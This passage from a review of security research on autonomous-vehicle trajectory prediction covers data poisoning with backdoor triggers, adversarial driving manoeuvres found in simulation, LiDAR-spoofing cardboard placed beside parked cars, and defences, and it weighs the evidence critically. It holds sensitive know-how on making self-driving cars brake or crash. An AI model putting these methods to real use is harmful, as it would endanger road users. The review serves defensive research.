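The test was open-loop, and the attack altered numbers inside the computer rather than what the sensors measured, so the test belongs at the lowest level of evidence even though the vehicle was real and moving. The test does show that networks running on live data, with the ordinary imperfections of real sensors, can be as sensitive to altered data as networks running on a curated dataset.

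### Corrupted maps and poisoned training data

Maps usually help a predictor to resist a false motion history. A model with a map can learn that a car wobbling towards the edge of a road is unlikely to be turning off if there is no turning there. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, adding a map to Trajectron++ reduced its ADE by 22% on normal data and 31% under attack. In SA-Attack's tests, the version with a map had a lower error under attack than the version without one (5.34 metres against 7.31), but its error rose by a larger proportion, from 1.99 metres. A predictor that relies on a map may also be vulnerable to errors in it. If the map showed a side road that did not exist, the model might forecast that passing cars would turn into it, even if everyone was driving normally. None of the attacks described here changes the map alone. Mohan and colleagues come closest, because three of their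 97 numbers describe the lane, but they altered these together with all the others and left separate tests to future work.

Poisoned training data can plant a backdoor in the predictor before the car is sold. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2023) describes its attack as the first of this kind on trajectory prediction for driving. The attacker adds examples in which a particular pattern of movement, the trigger, is always followed by a future trajectory that the attacker has chosen. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023) sorts possible triggers into categories and warns that standard accuracy scores don't reveal the backdoor, since ordinary test data doesn't contain the trigger. The paper recommends that companies inspect their training data by hand. Unlike the attacks above, poisoning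 requires access to the developer's data, but it lets the attacker choose a trigger that is easy to drive.

### Defences and their cost

Zhang and colleagues noticed that their altered paths changed acceleration unusually often, and based their defences on this. One defence, smoothing, replaces each position with the average of itself and its two neighbours, which removes small wobbles. Another, data augmentation, adds random perturbations to half of the training paths so that the model becomes less sensitive to them. In their tests, the attacker knew about the defence and took it into account.

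Together, augmentation and smoothing during both training and use cut the error under attack by 26% and raised the normal error by 11%. Smoothing only during use worked less well, cutting the error under attack by 13% and raising the normal error by 28%, because the model then received smoother paths than it had trained on. Smoothing only the paths that a detector flagged for erratic acceleration raised the normal error by just 6%, with a similar reduction in error under attack. The detector caught 88% of altered paths but also flagged 27% of normal ones. It would probably do worse against SA-Attack, whose paths are gentler.

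The defences also worked unevenly across scenes. In one example, a vehicle driving alongside the victim faked a lane change. The defences reduced the average sideways error from 1.27 to 0.91 metres, and the braking required by the planner's rules fell from 12 to 6 metres per second squared. In another, the attacker hid a real lane change behind a smooth path, and the defences had no useful effect because the path had no wobble to remove.

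Adversarial training changes the model itself. In each round, the developer attacks the current version and then trains it to forecast correctly despite the attack. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, found that the standard method works poorly on predictors such as AgentFormer, which use random numbers to generate several candidate paths. The randomness obscures the gradient, so the attacks used in training are weak and the model learns little from them. The altered data can also make the model ignore the motion history altogether.

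Their method, RobustTraj, replaces the random numbers with their average value while it searches for attacks. It also trains on unaltered data at the same time, penalises large changes in the model's internal summary of the history, and adds extra paths generated with a bicycle model. Cao, Xu and colleagues compared it with the earlier defences on AgentFormer and nuScenes, allowing shifts of up to one metre:

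| Defence | ADE, normal data | ADE under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 m | 8.57 m |
| Augmentation | 2.08 m | 7.22 m |
| Smoothing in training and use | 2.13 m | 6.79 m |
| Augmentation plus smoothing in training and use | 2.13 m | 6.62 m |
| Smoothing in use only | 2.41 m | 7.44 m |
| Detection, then smoothing | 2.03 m | 7.59 m |
| Standard adversarial training | 2.56 m | 6.81 m |
| RobustTraj | 1.95 m | 2.86 m |

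The older defences performed much as they had in the original study, even though the model and dataset were different. Augmentation with smoothing, for instance, cut the error under attack by 23% and raised the normal error by 15%. RobustTraj cut the error under attack by two-thirds and raised the normal error by only 5%.

There are two reasons for caution about that result. The attacks were limited in size but not by vehicle dynamics, so the 8.57 metres for the undefended model includes the effect of paths that no car could drive. RobustTraj was also trained and tested against closely related attacks. When the limit doubled from 0.5 to 1 metre, its error rose only from 2.73 to 2.86 metres. That may be real robustness, or the gradient search may have had trouble finding the model's remaining weaknesses. A search without gradients, such as DTP-Attack, could help to tell which.

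*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists further defences, including adversarial training guided by the meaning of a manoeuvre, and calls for more work on how well predictors withstand black-box attacks.

### Exact control and knowledge of the future

In all of these tests, the predictor receives the exact history the attacker computed. On the road, the victim's own sensors, detector and tracker would produce that history, and their errors could be as large as the perturbation. If a detected box shifted by 0.2 metres between scans, the error would obscure an attack limited to 0.2 metres, though it might also worsen the forecast by chance.

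Timing is another difficulty, because a driver doesn't know exactly when the victim's software samples the attacking vehicle's position. Most of the tests use two positions per second, and the attack tunes each of them. If the software samples a quarter of a second later than the attacker planned, it records different points on the same path. The three-second attacks cover several successive forecasts, but they also assume a known sampling schedule.

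AdvDO and SA-Attack also give the attacker the recorded future of every vehicle in the scene, which a real attacker would have to forecast. Zhang and colleagues found evidence that forecasts work almost as well, but they tested only 75 Apolloscape scenes and one predictor, GRIP++. The result is consistent with their other finding that surrounding traffic barely affects the attack. Making the victim record the right positions at the right moments is probably harder than forecasting the traffic.

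## Can a driver carry out an adversarial manoeuvre on a real road?

A path is feasible if a car could drive it. An attacker must also work out the path before the opportunity passes, then drive it at the right moment and closely enough for the victim's sensors to record it. The studies of altered data deal mainly with feasibility. Other researchers have searched for ways of driving that lead a complete self-driving system into a collision, whether or not its forecasts go wrong.

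### How closely must the attacker follow the path?

Zhang and colleagues limit the alterations to one metre because a car in the middle of an urban lane can move about that far sideways without entering the next lane. The attacker has to reproduce the altered path with errors much smaller than the alterations themselves. A three-second attack on the Apolloscape recordings specifies 11 positions over five seconds.

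Research on drugs and driving gives some idea of how steadily people steer. *On-the-road driving performance after use of the antihistamines mequitazine and l-mequitazine* describes the standard test, in which people drive 100 kilometres on a main road at a constant 95 km/h and try to hold a steady position in the lane. Instruments record that position four times a second, and its standard deviation measures weaving. An increase of 2.4 centimetres is comparable to the effect of 0.5 grams of alcohol per litre of blood. Researchers have long treated larger increases as clinically relevant, according to Jongen, Vermeeren and colleagues (2017) in *A pooled analysis of on-the-road highway driving studies in actual traffic*.

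That increase is about an eighth of 0.2 metres, the smallest perturbation limit mentioned earlier, but it comes on top of a sober driver's weaving. If a few centimetres count as a meaningful change, unsteady steering probably wouldn't defeat a one-metre attack. However, the drivers in these tests only had to hold one line. An attacker has to reach a series of set positions at set times, which is harder.

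Small errors in speed add up faster. A driver who goes 1 km/h too fast for three seconds ends up 0.83 metres too far ahead. If the excess is constant, the path keeps its shape and the forecast may hardly change. Speed errors matter more when the attack itself consists of small changes in speed. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the attacker drives about 10 metres ahead of the victim at a slightly unsteady speed, and the predictor wrongly forecasts that the attacker will brake. The forecast positions are on average 2.99 metres too far back, compared with 0.22 metres without the attack. A human driver's unintended speed changes could strengthen or cancel the intended ones. Zhang and colleagues give no figure for how accurately driving software would follow the path.

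A real victim might also brake at the first false forecast, and the attacker would have computed the rest of the path for a scene in which the victim had not braked. The false forecasts might continue, since they depend mostly on the attacker's own movement, but the attacker's forecast path might no longer cross the victim's.

Zhang and colleagues tested complete driving software in the LGSVL simulator, where a fake lane change made a car running Baidu's Apollo 6.0 brake. Apollo's predictor read two seconds of history at ten positions per second, so an attack can also work with much denser sampling than in the urban datasets. However, the simulated attacker had no difficulty controlling the pedals or steering. A real attacker would also have only seconds to compute the path and start driving it, unless the manoeuvre was prepared in advance.

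### A search for lawful but dangerous driving

Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, built Acero, a tool that prepares manoeuvres in this way. It places an attacking car near a victim that runs complete driving software in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It searches for throttle, brake and steering commands that lead the victim to break a safety rule. In the threat model, the attacker knows which software the victim runs and can measure the victim's speed and relative position.

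The seven safety rules, which Song and colleagues call missions, come from standards published by the US road safety regulator. The victim must stay in its lane, keep out of restricted areas and follow the car in front safely. It must also respond to stationary obstacles, to vehicles that cut in, to oncoming vehicles that stray into its path, and to pedestrians, cyclists and animals. Song and colleagues wrote the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how a system behaves over time. The rules take one of two forms:

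□( distance to the forbidden area > 0 )

□( time to collision > τ )

The box means "always". Time to collision is the gap to the other object divided by the closing speed. The threshold τ is the time the victim needs to stop under full braking. For the car-following rule, which applies to systems that a person supervises, τ also includes a human reaction time.

These formulas yield a score, called robustness, for how close the victim is to breaking a rule. Suppose the gap to an obstacle is 20 metres and is closing at 5 metres per second. The time to collision is 4 seconds, and if τ is 3 seconds, the robustness is 1 second. The search tries to push this number below zero in repeated rounds:

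1. Acero divides the area that the attacking car can reach next into a grid and picks a command that leads to each cell.
2. It tries each command in the simulator, records the victim's robustness and takes the scene back to where it was.
3. It discards commands that break the attacker's own constraints and keeps the one that brings the victim closest to a violation.

The next round concentrates on the direction that worked. Acero rewinds the scene by restarting it and replaying all the earlier commands. Otherwise the driving software, which stores recent camera frames, would react to an attempt that Acero had discarded. The search needs no gradients, but it needs a copy of the victim's software that runs in the simulator.

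The attacking car must obey signals and speed limits, drive on the correct side of the road, avoid collisions, and keep a safe distance when following and changing lanes. It may not brake and accelerate at the same time, or use more than 60% of full throttle, braking or steering. Without these constraints, the search could succeed simply by making the victim hit the attacker. The manoeuvres are "lawful" only in a narrow sense, because none of the constraints rules out careless or inconsiderate driving, which can itself be an offence.

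### The attacks Acero found

Song and colleagues tested two open-source systems. Openpilot is driver-assistance software that keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead while a person supervises, and Autoware is meant to drive without supervision. They ran 1,000 test cases for each rule, half of them with extra traffic and varied weather. Acero found 219 attacks in 2,000 cases against openpilot and 122 in 5,000 cases against Autoware. Many of these were variations on the same manoeuvre. Grouping them by the shape of the attacker's path left 28 distinct attacks, 13 on openpilot and 15 on Autoware.

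In 57.8% of the 341 successful cases, the victim hit a third party's vehicle. It hit a pedestrian or cyclist in 8.5% and a stationary object in 7%. In the other 27%, openpilot left its lane without hitting anything.

These shares describe what the search found, not the odds of a crash on the road. The simulators did not support automatic emergency braking, which Song and colleagues acknowledge might have prevented some of the collisions. They add that emergency braking systems often fail to detect pedestrians and cyclists, and that a sudden stop can cause a collision from behind. Openpilot also relied on a camera alone in the simulations, although on real cars it may use radar too.

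The figure for pedestrians and cyclists needs particular caution. When Song and colleagues switched off the guidance and let the attacker drive at random within the constraints, the number of violations fell for almost every rule but stayed about the same for the rule on pedestrians and cyclists. In the driving logs, Autoware's tracker often missed small moving objects whatever the attacker did. Some of these collisions may therefore be due to an ordinary defect in Autoware rather than to the attacker's driving.

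### A hidden bend and a police car that seemed to turn

In one of the attacks on openpilot, the victim is travelling at 36 km/h when the attacker's car brakes in front of it. The victim slows down, and for about a second the attacker's car hides a bend in the road. The attacker then speeds up and follows the bend, but the victim continues straight, mounts the pavement and hits a concrete wall. Song and colleagues explain that openpilot uses only a short history of camera frames. They argue that a person would have seen the bend before the car hid it and remembered it.

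Nothing in this attack requires a false forecast of the attacker's movement. The attacker's car really does brake, accelerate and turn, and openpilot could track all of this correctly and still hit the wall, because what it lacks is information about the road. When four of the researchers examined the driving logs for the 28 distinct attacks, a blocked view was the most common cause:

| What went wrong | openpilot | Autoware |
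|---|---|---|
| The attacker's car blocked the view | 7 | 6 |
| The perception software made an error | 6 | 4 |
| The planner made an error | 0 | 5 |

The second row groups incorrect forecasts with misclassified objects and lost tracks, so at most ten of the 28 attacks can have worked by misleading a predictor. In the five planning errors, the victim perceived the scene correctly but still failed to avoid the crash. Three of these errors came from badly chosen settings. In one case, Autoware skipped a step that would have slowed the car, because the relevant distance was set to zero by default. When Song and colleagues changed the setting and replayed the attack, the victim no longer crashed.

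Another Autoware crash does involve false motion. A police car is stationary in the victim's path throughout, and without an attacker the victim stops behind it. The attacker starts to change lanes, gives up and passes close to the police car. Autoware has correctly detected both vehicles, but it confuses them as they come close together and transfers the attacker's predicted path to the police car. It then predicts that the police car will turn out of the way, and the victim drives into it.

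A large attacking vehicle should block more of the view, but the results only partly support this. In the tests without extra traffic, the attacker drove a truck in 33 of the 40 successful attacks on the car-following rule and in all 17 on the rule about pedestrians and cyclists. With extra traffic, the attacker drove a truck in 19 of 78 successful attacks on the first rule and 4 of 12 on the second.

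The remedy depends on the cause. Training a predictor on altered paths doesn't help with a bend that the car can't see. For attacks that block the view, Song and colleagues suggest more cameras, because it is harder for one vehicle to block the front and side views at the same time.

### Repeating an attack imperfectly

To estimate what would happen if a person drove the attacking car, Song and colleagues replayed one example of each distinct attack ten times, adding a random error of up to 5% to every throttle, brake and steering command. The attacks still worked in about 25% of replays against openpilot and 27% against Autoware. A replay counted as a success only if the attacker also kept to all seven constraints.

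Song and colleagues conclude that a human driver could carry out the attacks without following the path precisely. But an error of at most 5% made about three-quarters of the attempts fail, so the result can equally be read as evidence that the attacks are unreliable. The researchers consider 5% a realistic error for a person, but they did not measure it on real drivers. They also left the timing of the commands unchanged, and a late reaction could matter more than pressing the accelerator slightly too hard.

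On the other hand, the simulated attacker in their replay repeated fixed commands with errors and never corrected them, whereas a person who drifted off course would steer back. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) makes a related criticism of test vehicles that follow a script, because they cannot respond to the car under test. A skilled driver who watches the victim might do better than 25%, if they can tell which correction would help.

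Success also depends on the starting distance and the weather. In the simpler cut-in tests, about 70% of the successful attacks began with the distance between the two cars within a single five-metre range. If the attacker started too close, the cars collided, and if too far away, the victim's car did not react. Across 14 weather settings, the attacks on openpilot worked in an average of 37% of settings and those on Autoware in 23%. One attack on openpilot, in which the attacker cuts in from a patch of glare on a wet road, succeeded only when the sun was overhead and the road was reflective.

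A search for a manoeuvre took about four minutes on average against openpilot and nine against Autoware, which is too long to run while the attacker waits in traffic. Song and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who chooses the place, time of day, vehicle model and software in advance, finds a manoeuvre in simulation and then performs it on the road. The attacker would need a victim to arrive at nearly the right speed and distance, but could let unsuitable cars pass until one did.

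### Braking ahead of adaptive cruise control

An attacker can also force a reaction without hiding anything. In *D4+*, Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025) simulated four cars in a row on a busy motorway, with the attacker in front and no room to change lanes. The other three used adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a set distance from the car ahead. The attacker's goal was to make two of the followers collide while avoiding being hit itself.

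Once a follower is close to the car in front, its controller works out an acceleration a from two differences:

a = K₁ · (gap − set distance) + K₂ · (speed of the car in front − own speed)

K₁ and K₂ determine how strongly the car responds to each. The formula contains no forecast, so the attacker has no predictor to mislead. The followers respond to real changes in the speed of the car ahead, and each one passes a disturbance on to the next. In many of the successful attacks, the attacker got the followers to accelerate and then braked hard, leaving one of them too little room to stop.

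Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues compared two methods of searching for such patterns. With the cars already at a steady speed, one method found 1,840 crashes and the other 869, so the totals depend on the search method as much as on the cars. Crashes were most frequent when the controllers aimed for gaps of 7 to 9 metres, and least frequent at 11 metres or more. At very short distances, the attacker itself tended to be hit. In tests of a simpler braking pattern with a 2-metre gap, the car behind hit the attacker in all 100 trials, with either search method.

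All of these gaps are short. The longest that Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues tested was 15 metres, which a car covers in 0.75 seconds at the lowest speed tested, 20 metres per second. Drivers commonly learn to leave two seconds. The controllers also kept the same distance at every speed, although Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues recommend a safer design that leaves more room as speed rises. The study therefore shows how a badly spaced line of cars can fail, but it is much weaker evidence about cars that follow at a normal distance.

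The attacker also had more freedom than in Acero and could brake as hard as the car allowed. Full braking on a motorway for no visible reason would be hard to pass off as ordinary driving. In the tests of simpler patterns, the colliding cars differed in speed by only 6 to 9 km/h on average, but by 25 km/h in the worst case.

### Would a human driver have crashed too?

Human drivers also crash when another driver brakes suddenly or cuts in front of them. If a manoeuvre is as dangerous for human drivers as it is for self-driving cars, it is better described as dangerous driving than as a weakness of self-driving cars.

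Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues give two replies. First, once an attacker has found a manoeuvre that works against one model of car, others could repeat it anywhere with predictable results. Second, the attacker can be confident that the self-driving car won't hit the attacking car, whereas a human driver is less predictable and might well hit it. Both replies assume that the real car behaves like the simulated one. They are also about the scale of the threat and the attacker's safety, so they don't establish whether a human driver would have avoided the crash.

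Whether a human driver would also fail probably depends on the attack. At 20 metres per second with a gap of 7 metres, a following car takes about a third of a second to reach the place where the car in front began to brake, which gives a person little chance to react. The hidden bend is more likely to exploit a weakness specific to software, if Song and colleagues are right that a person would remember the road. However, neither Song and colleagues nor Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues tested human drivers in the victim's place.

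Researchers could compare people and software directly by seating volunteers in a driving simulator, starting them at the same speed and distance as the software, and having the attacking car make the same manoeuvre. They would also need to run each scene without the attacker, to measure how often people and software collide anyway. For openpilot, they should add a third group in which a person supervises the software, because that is how people are supposed to use it. A manoeuvre that often causes a collision when the software is driving, but rarely when an attentive person is, would meaningfully count as an attack on the software.

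### The missing road test

No published experiment appears to have tested an adversarial manoeuvre against a full-size automated vehicle, either on a closed track or on a public road. The main studies of such manoeuvres have gone no further than simulated driving, the second of the six levels of evidence.

In May 2025, Celik, Ukkusuri and colleagues, from the teams behind Acero and *D4+*, reported on a joint project funded by the US Department of Transportation (*Finding Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicle Stacks to Physical Adversaries*). They worked on new search methods and ran their driving experiments in simulation. They listed closed-track tests, with human drivers performing the adversarial manoeuvres, as future work. Such tests would show whether a person can drive the attacking car accurately enough, but not whether a person in the victim's place would also crash.

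Some newer work comes closer to real vehicles but doesn't fill the gap. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that can pass commands from a simulator to physical vehicles. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that mixes physical and virtual testing, with background vehicles that become more aggressive when the car under test copes well. Both are tools for developers, who can set up the scene and repeat it as often as they like. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), an attacker drives ahead of a physical victim, but the victim is a small model car, and the attacker misleads it with patterns on a phone screen.

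The example closest to real traffic is a video posted online in 2020, which Song and colleagues use to introduce their paper. A car passes a Tesla on the left, Autopilot steers the Tesla off the road, and the Tesla's driver has to take over. They describe the other driver's behaviour as possibly aggressive but not malicious. The video doesn't show what the software perceived, so viewers can't tell from it whether Autopilot wrongly predicted the other car's motion or simply moved away because the car came too close.

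## Can objects around a parked car make it seem to move?

Researchers have tested attacks with roadside objects in more realistic conditions than they have tested adversarial manoeuvres. Lou and colleagues tested their attack with real cardboard, a real LiDAR and a moving test car.

### How cardboard shifts the box

A sheet of cardboard next to a parked car also reflects the LiDAR's laser light, which adds points near the car's outline. The detector may treat these points as part of the car and draw a box that is too far to one side or faces the wrong way. Earlier attacks used objects this way to make a detector miss a car altogether. Lou and colleagues wanted the detector to still detect the car, but in the wrong place.

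To find out what errors objects can cause, they simulated 500 placements around the parked car in each of 100 nuScenes scenes, then did the same in a scene they had recorded themselves. Most position errors were within one metre in either direction, which is also the limit Zhang and colleagues set for altered positions. The heading errors fell into distinct groups, and in one of these the box faced almost backwards.

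Most of these errors don't help an attacker. When the researchers put two pieces of cardboard at random positions near a parked car, the software predicted that the car would move, but away from the victim's path. They then tried many placements in a brute-force search and found one that led the software to plan a sudden stop, but the effect disappeared when the victim approached faster.

### Why the latest frame matters most

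A predictor uses several past states of the parked car, and the victim's speed determines where the victim was when its LiDAR recorded each one. An attacker who needs a particular error in every state therefore has to know the speed in advance. To try to remove this requirement, Lou and colleagues examined how much each state affects the prediction.

They used projected gradient descent to alter one of the five states that the predictor reads, and added random noise to the other four. They then measured the average distance between the parked car's forecast path and the victim's planned path, where a shorter distance means a more threatening forecast.

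| State altered | Trajectron++ | AgentFormer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 m | 6.3 m |
| Four before the latest | 6.1 m | 5.9 m |
| Three before the latest | 6.1 m | 5.8 m |
| Two before the latest | 5.9 m | 5.8 m |
| One before the latest | 3.0 m | 5.0 m |
| Latest | 2.7 m | 3.9 m |

A constant-velocity predictor helps explain the pattern. Suppose the latest box is 0.5 metres closer to the road than the one recorded half a second earlier. The predictor calculates a speed of 1 metre per second and forecasts that the car will move 3 metres in the next three seconds. If the same jump affects only the oldest box, the recent boxes show a stationary car and the forecast is correct. An error in the second-latest box can also create a false speed, because the car then appears to jump back to its true position. Trajectron++ and AgentFormer are more complicated, but Lou and colleagues give a similar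 explanation for them. Trajectron++ processes the states in order and relies heavily on the last one, while AgentFormer measures all positions relative to the latest frame.

The attacker can therefore concentrate on one place in the road, called the attack point. When the victim reaches it, the LiDAR scans the parked car and the cardboard from the same angle, whatever the victim's speed. The earlier states still vary with speed, but they matter less.

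### Working backwards from error to object

The obvious way to design the attack is to try placements one after another and run the whole driving pipeline each time. Lou and colleagues instead begin with the box error that would do the most harm and then look for a placement that produces it. The desired error, δ, has three parts: a shift along each of two axes and a change of heading. The search chooses δ to minimise

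average over v of [ ‖Yᵥ(δ) − Pᵥ‖ + d(δ) ]

Here v is the victim's speed, Yᵥ(δ) is the path the victim forecasts for the parked car, and Pᵥ is the path the victim has planned for itself. The first term is small when the two paths come close together. The second, d(δ), is the distance from δ to the nearest error that a sampled placement produced. Without it, the search might choose a box error that no arrangement of objects could cause.

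The method has four steps:

1. It samples a limited number of placements and records the box error from each.
2. It uses projected gradient descent to find harmful errors similar to those in the sample, and keeps only those that make the two paths cross.
3. It pairs each harmful error with the placement that comes closest to producing it. For this it uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard way of matching two lists at the lowest total cost.
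4. It tries small changes to each chosen placement to get closer to the desired error.

In this order, the search needs gradients only from the predictor, and it treats the detector as something to sample.

### What "collision rate" means

Lou and colleagues tested the attack on recorded data from 100 nuScenes scenes in which the recording car drives past a parked one. They added three small clusters of artificial points to the LiDAR scans and simulated speeds from half to one and a half times the original. With up to 2,000 queries to the victim's software, the attack reached a "collision rate" of 63%. Even with 400 queries, it did better than the brute-force search did with 2,000.

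The term is misleading, because nothing collided. The rate is the share of cases in which the parked car's forecast path crossed the victim's planned path, so that the outlines of the two vehicles would overlap at some future moment. Both paths exist only in the software, and the parked car never moves. Any danger comes from what the victim does to avoid the predicted crash.

The researchers also compared the planner's output with and without the attack. With 100 queries, the attack changed more than half of 400 planned paths in ways they call hazardous, meaning sudden braking, sudden acceleration or a lane change. The brute-force search produced 12% fewer hazardous changes. But the thresholds for these labels are low. A planned path counts as sudden braking if it falls more than 2 metres behind the original at any point. If the plan covers three seconds, steady braking of about 0.44 metres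 per second squared is enough, which is gentler than an ordinary stop at a traffic light. A sideways shift of more than one metre counts as a lane change, although a car in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane could move that far and barely reach the line. Some of the planned reactions may have been dangerous, but the total doesn't show how many.

The simulated objects also differ from those in the road test. The search placed them in a space above the parked car, four metres square and one metre high, so some could have been hanging in mid-air. The simulation therefore shows how sensitive the pipeline is to a few extra points across many streets, but it is weaker evidence of what someone could do with objects standing on the ground.

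The attack had less effect on a predictor it wasn't designed for. When the researchers tested placements designed for Trajectron++ on AgentFormer, the paths crossed in at most 31% of cases. This only partly tested an attack without inside knowledge, because the attacker still knew the victim's detector.

### Cardboard beside a real car

For the road test, Lou and colleagues placed two A3 sheets of cardboard on stands near a parked Tesla Model 3. They computed the sheets' positions from data recorded at 5 km/h, then drove the test car past at about 5 or 10 km/h, with the Tesla on its left in some trials and on its right in others. They counted a trial as a success if the planned path differed from the original by more than one metre on average.

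With the Tesla on the left, the attack succeeded in five of five trials at 5 km/h and four of five at 10 km/h. With the Tesla on the right, it succeeded in four of five at 5 km/h and five of five at 10 km/h. Random placement failed in all five trials on each side. Without any cardboard, the software correctly forecast that the Tesla would stay still.

Five trials per condition leave a lot of room for chance. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the underlying success rate when the number of trials is small:

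( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the observed share of successes, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The last column of the table shows the formula's results for the published counts.

| Test | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computed positions, both sides and both speeds | 18 of 20 | 70–97% |
| Random positions, both sides | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
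| Positions from brute-force search, left side | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Cardboard moved by 0.1 m | 3 of 5 | 23–88% |
| Cardboard moved by 0.3 m | 1 of 5 | 4–62% |
| Cardboard turned by up to 30° | 5 of 5 | 57–100% |
| Victim's path moved 1 m sideways | 5 of 10 | 24–76% |

The computed positions clearly work better than random ones, but their advantage over brute force is less certain. On the left side, the computed positions succeeded in nine of ten trials and the brute-force positions in six. If the two methods were equally good, a lead at least this large would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

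The intervals cover only the chance variation between repeated trials in these two scenes. All 20 main trials used the same parked car, test car and driving software, so they give little evidence of how often the attack would work on another street. The nuScenes test covers more variety, but its 63% isn't directly comparable because it counts crossing paths, while the road test counts changes to the plan.

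The detector divides space into cells about 10 centimetres wide, so small movements of the cardboard matter. If most of a board's points stay in the same cells when it moves, the detector's input is nearly the same. Moving the board 30 centimetres puts the points in different cells and changes the box error. Turning it leaves most points in their original cells or the ones next to them, which may be why rotation had no visible effect.

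Shifting the victim's path by one metre is a severe test because it takes the car to the edge of an urban lane. The attack succeeded in two of five trials when the victim was further left and in three of five when it was further right. In one of the trials further right, the software planned a lane change instead of braking.

The low test speed is a more serious limitation. At 5 km/h, a car that brakes at 3 metres per second squared stops in about 0.3 metres, so even an abrupt stop is unlikely to hurt anyone. The test car's LiDAR made ten scans per second and the car moved only 14 centimetres between scans, so one scan was always within about 7 centimetres of the attack point. At 50 km/h, the car would move 1.4 metres between scans, and the nearest scan could be 70 centimetres away. The nuScenes recordings include faster driving, but Lou and colleagues did not test real cardboard at normal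 urban speeds.

The effect may also be brief. The researchers acknowledge that a car that brakes at the attack point may return to normal within a few frames, once the false state is no longer the latest. The software processed the recordings only after the drive, so the trials can't show whether the car would brake hard or hesitate for a fraction of a second.

The test car's software detected objects with LiDAR alone. A camera would have shown a parked car with a board next to it, although a detector using the camera could also make mistakes. Lou and colleagues suggest that objects with chosen shapes and textures might mislead LiDAR and cameras together, but they leave this to future work.

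### Defences against misplaced boxes

The attack often makes the parked car's heading change in ways that no real car could manage. Lou and colleagues therefore propose a check based on the kinematic bicycle model. Between two frames, a car's heading can change by at most

Δh = v · Δt · tan(θ) / L

where v is the car's speed, Δt is the time between frames, θ is the largest steering angle and L is the distance between the front and rear axles. The researchers set θ to 1 radian and L to 2.5 metres. If a parked car's box appears to drift at 0.5 metres per second, its heading can change by only about 9 degrees in half a second. A box that turns to face backwards far exceeds this. If at least two frames break the limit, the software replaces the suspicious states with ones predicted from earlier frames.

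They tested this check and three existing defences on 400 attacked scenes, using the weaker attack with 100 queries:

| Defence | Share of crossing paths | Other result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | |
| Heading check | 25% | Flagged 178 of 400 scenes |
| Consistency check (PercepGuard) | Not given | Flagged 4 of 400 scenes |
| Adversarial training | 35% | Normal final error rose from 2.18 to 2.22 m |
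| Randomised detector | 18% | Much more computation |

PercepGuard checks whether an object's movement over time fits its type, for example whether something labelled a person moves like a car. It catches few of these attacks because the box still looks like a car and moves only slightly. The randomised detector switches off random parts of its neural network and repeats the detection five times, which makes it harder for an attacker to cause a precise error. This detector reduced crossings the most, but a moving car has little time for repeated calculations.

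The heading check takes little computation, but the researchers give no false-alarm rate for it, and a detector can confuse the front of a car with the back even without an attack. They also don't describe an attacker who knows about the check. Their method already sorts box errors by heading, so such an attacker could exclude the reversed boxes and search among the others. That might weaken the attack, but it would also leave the check less to detect.

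### Making the false motion last

Yu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*, tried to prolong the effect. Their method, OMP-Attack, finds a harmful box error for the latest frame, then repeats the search as if the previous frame were the latest. Five rounds produce a sequence of five errors, each of which would mislead the forecast made at that frame.

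One fixed set of objects then has to produce the whole sequence as the victim approaches. The method searches for suitable positions using particle swarm optimisation, scoring each candidate by how well the detected errors match the desired ones in position, heading and the overall shape of the false path. The search treats each object as a single point, so that the result depends less on the object's size and angle.

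Yu and colleagues compared this with their own run of the earlier attack on 50 nuScenes scenes. At the attack point, the paths crossed in 64% of scenes under OMP-Attack and 42% under the earlier attack. The gap was wider when they averaged the results over the attack point and the three frames before it:

| Frame | Earlier attack | OMP-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Three before the attack point | 26% | 38% |
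| Two before | 10% | 58% |
| One before | 24% | 52% |
| At the attack point | 42% | 64% |
| Average | 26% | 53% |

Repeated false forecasts are more likely than a single one to affect a real car, but this test was open-loop, meaning the car's motion did not respond to the forecasts. A real car that braked at the first false forecast would reach the remaining positions later and more slowly than the attacker had assumed.

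The results also vary in ways that are hard to explain. The share of crossings was 50% with 5 particles in the search, 64% with 10, 44% with 15 and 68% with 20. It ranged from 46% to 72% when the researchers changed the angle of the simulated objects, and from 40% to 70% when they changed the size. Yu and colleagues describe the attack as stable because the average distance between the paths changed less. But with 50 scenes, a difference of 10 or 20 percentage points between two versions of the attack may be due to chance.

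The same caution applies to their finding that the earlier attack fails as soon as the victim misses the attack point. When they moved the victim by 0.1 metres, the average distance between the two paths under that attack rose from 7.2 to 10.3 metres. This is more than the 8.9 metres measured with no objects in the scene, so the objects made the forecast less threatening than no attack at all, which is odd if the attack had merely lost its effect. In the real trials by Lou and colleagues, the cardboard still worked half the time after a shift of one metre. OMP-Attack may well tolerate a misplaced victim better than the earlier attack, but this comparison probably exaggerates the difference.

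OMP-Attack also lost most of its advantage over the earlier attack when the victim car used a predictor the attack wasn't designed for. When object positions chosen for the original predictor were tested on AgentFormer, the paths crossed in 26% of scenes under OMP-Attack and 28% under the earlier attack, although OMP-Attack changed the planned path slightly more.

The main paper reports experiments only on nuScenes recordings with simulated objects (level 2), so the evidence for longer-lasting false motion is weaker than the evidence for a single false forecast. To sustain the false motion, one fixed arrangement of cardboard would have to cause the right error from each of five viewpoints, and physical trials so far have tested the error from only one viewpoint.

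### Stopping a car without false motion

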